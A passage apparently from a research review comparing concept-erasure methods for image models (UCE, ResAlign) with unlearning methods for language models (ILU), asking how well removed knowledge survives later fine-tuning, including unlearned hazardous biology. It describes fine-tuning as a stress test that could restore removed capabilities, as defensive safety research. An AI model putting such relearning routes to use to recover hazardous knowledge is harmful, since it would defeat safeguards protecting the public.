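UCE has no close counterpart among these text methods. It edits the layers through which a prompt enters an image model, whereas a language model uses the same layers to process the question and produce the answer. UCE's durability in the celebrity experiments is therefore weak evidence that a similar edit would last in a language model.

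Methods in the two fields also need different amounts of preparation for further training. ILU resisted six kinds of fine-tuning after using only one in its penalty, whereas ResAlign needed varied pictures to work well. But all the language models in these durability tests have 9 billion weights or fewer, and the fine-tuning tasks are mostly short exercises with a single correct answer. Fine-tuning on long scientific texts would be a harder test for ILU, because they would share much more vocabulary and background knowledge with the hazardous biology the model had unlearned.
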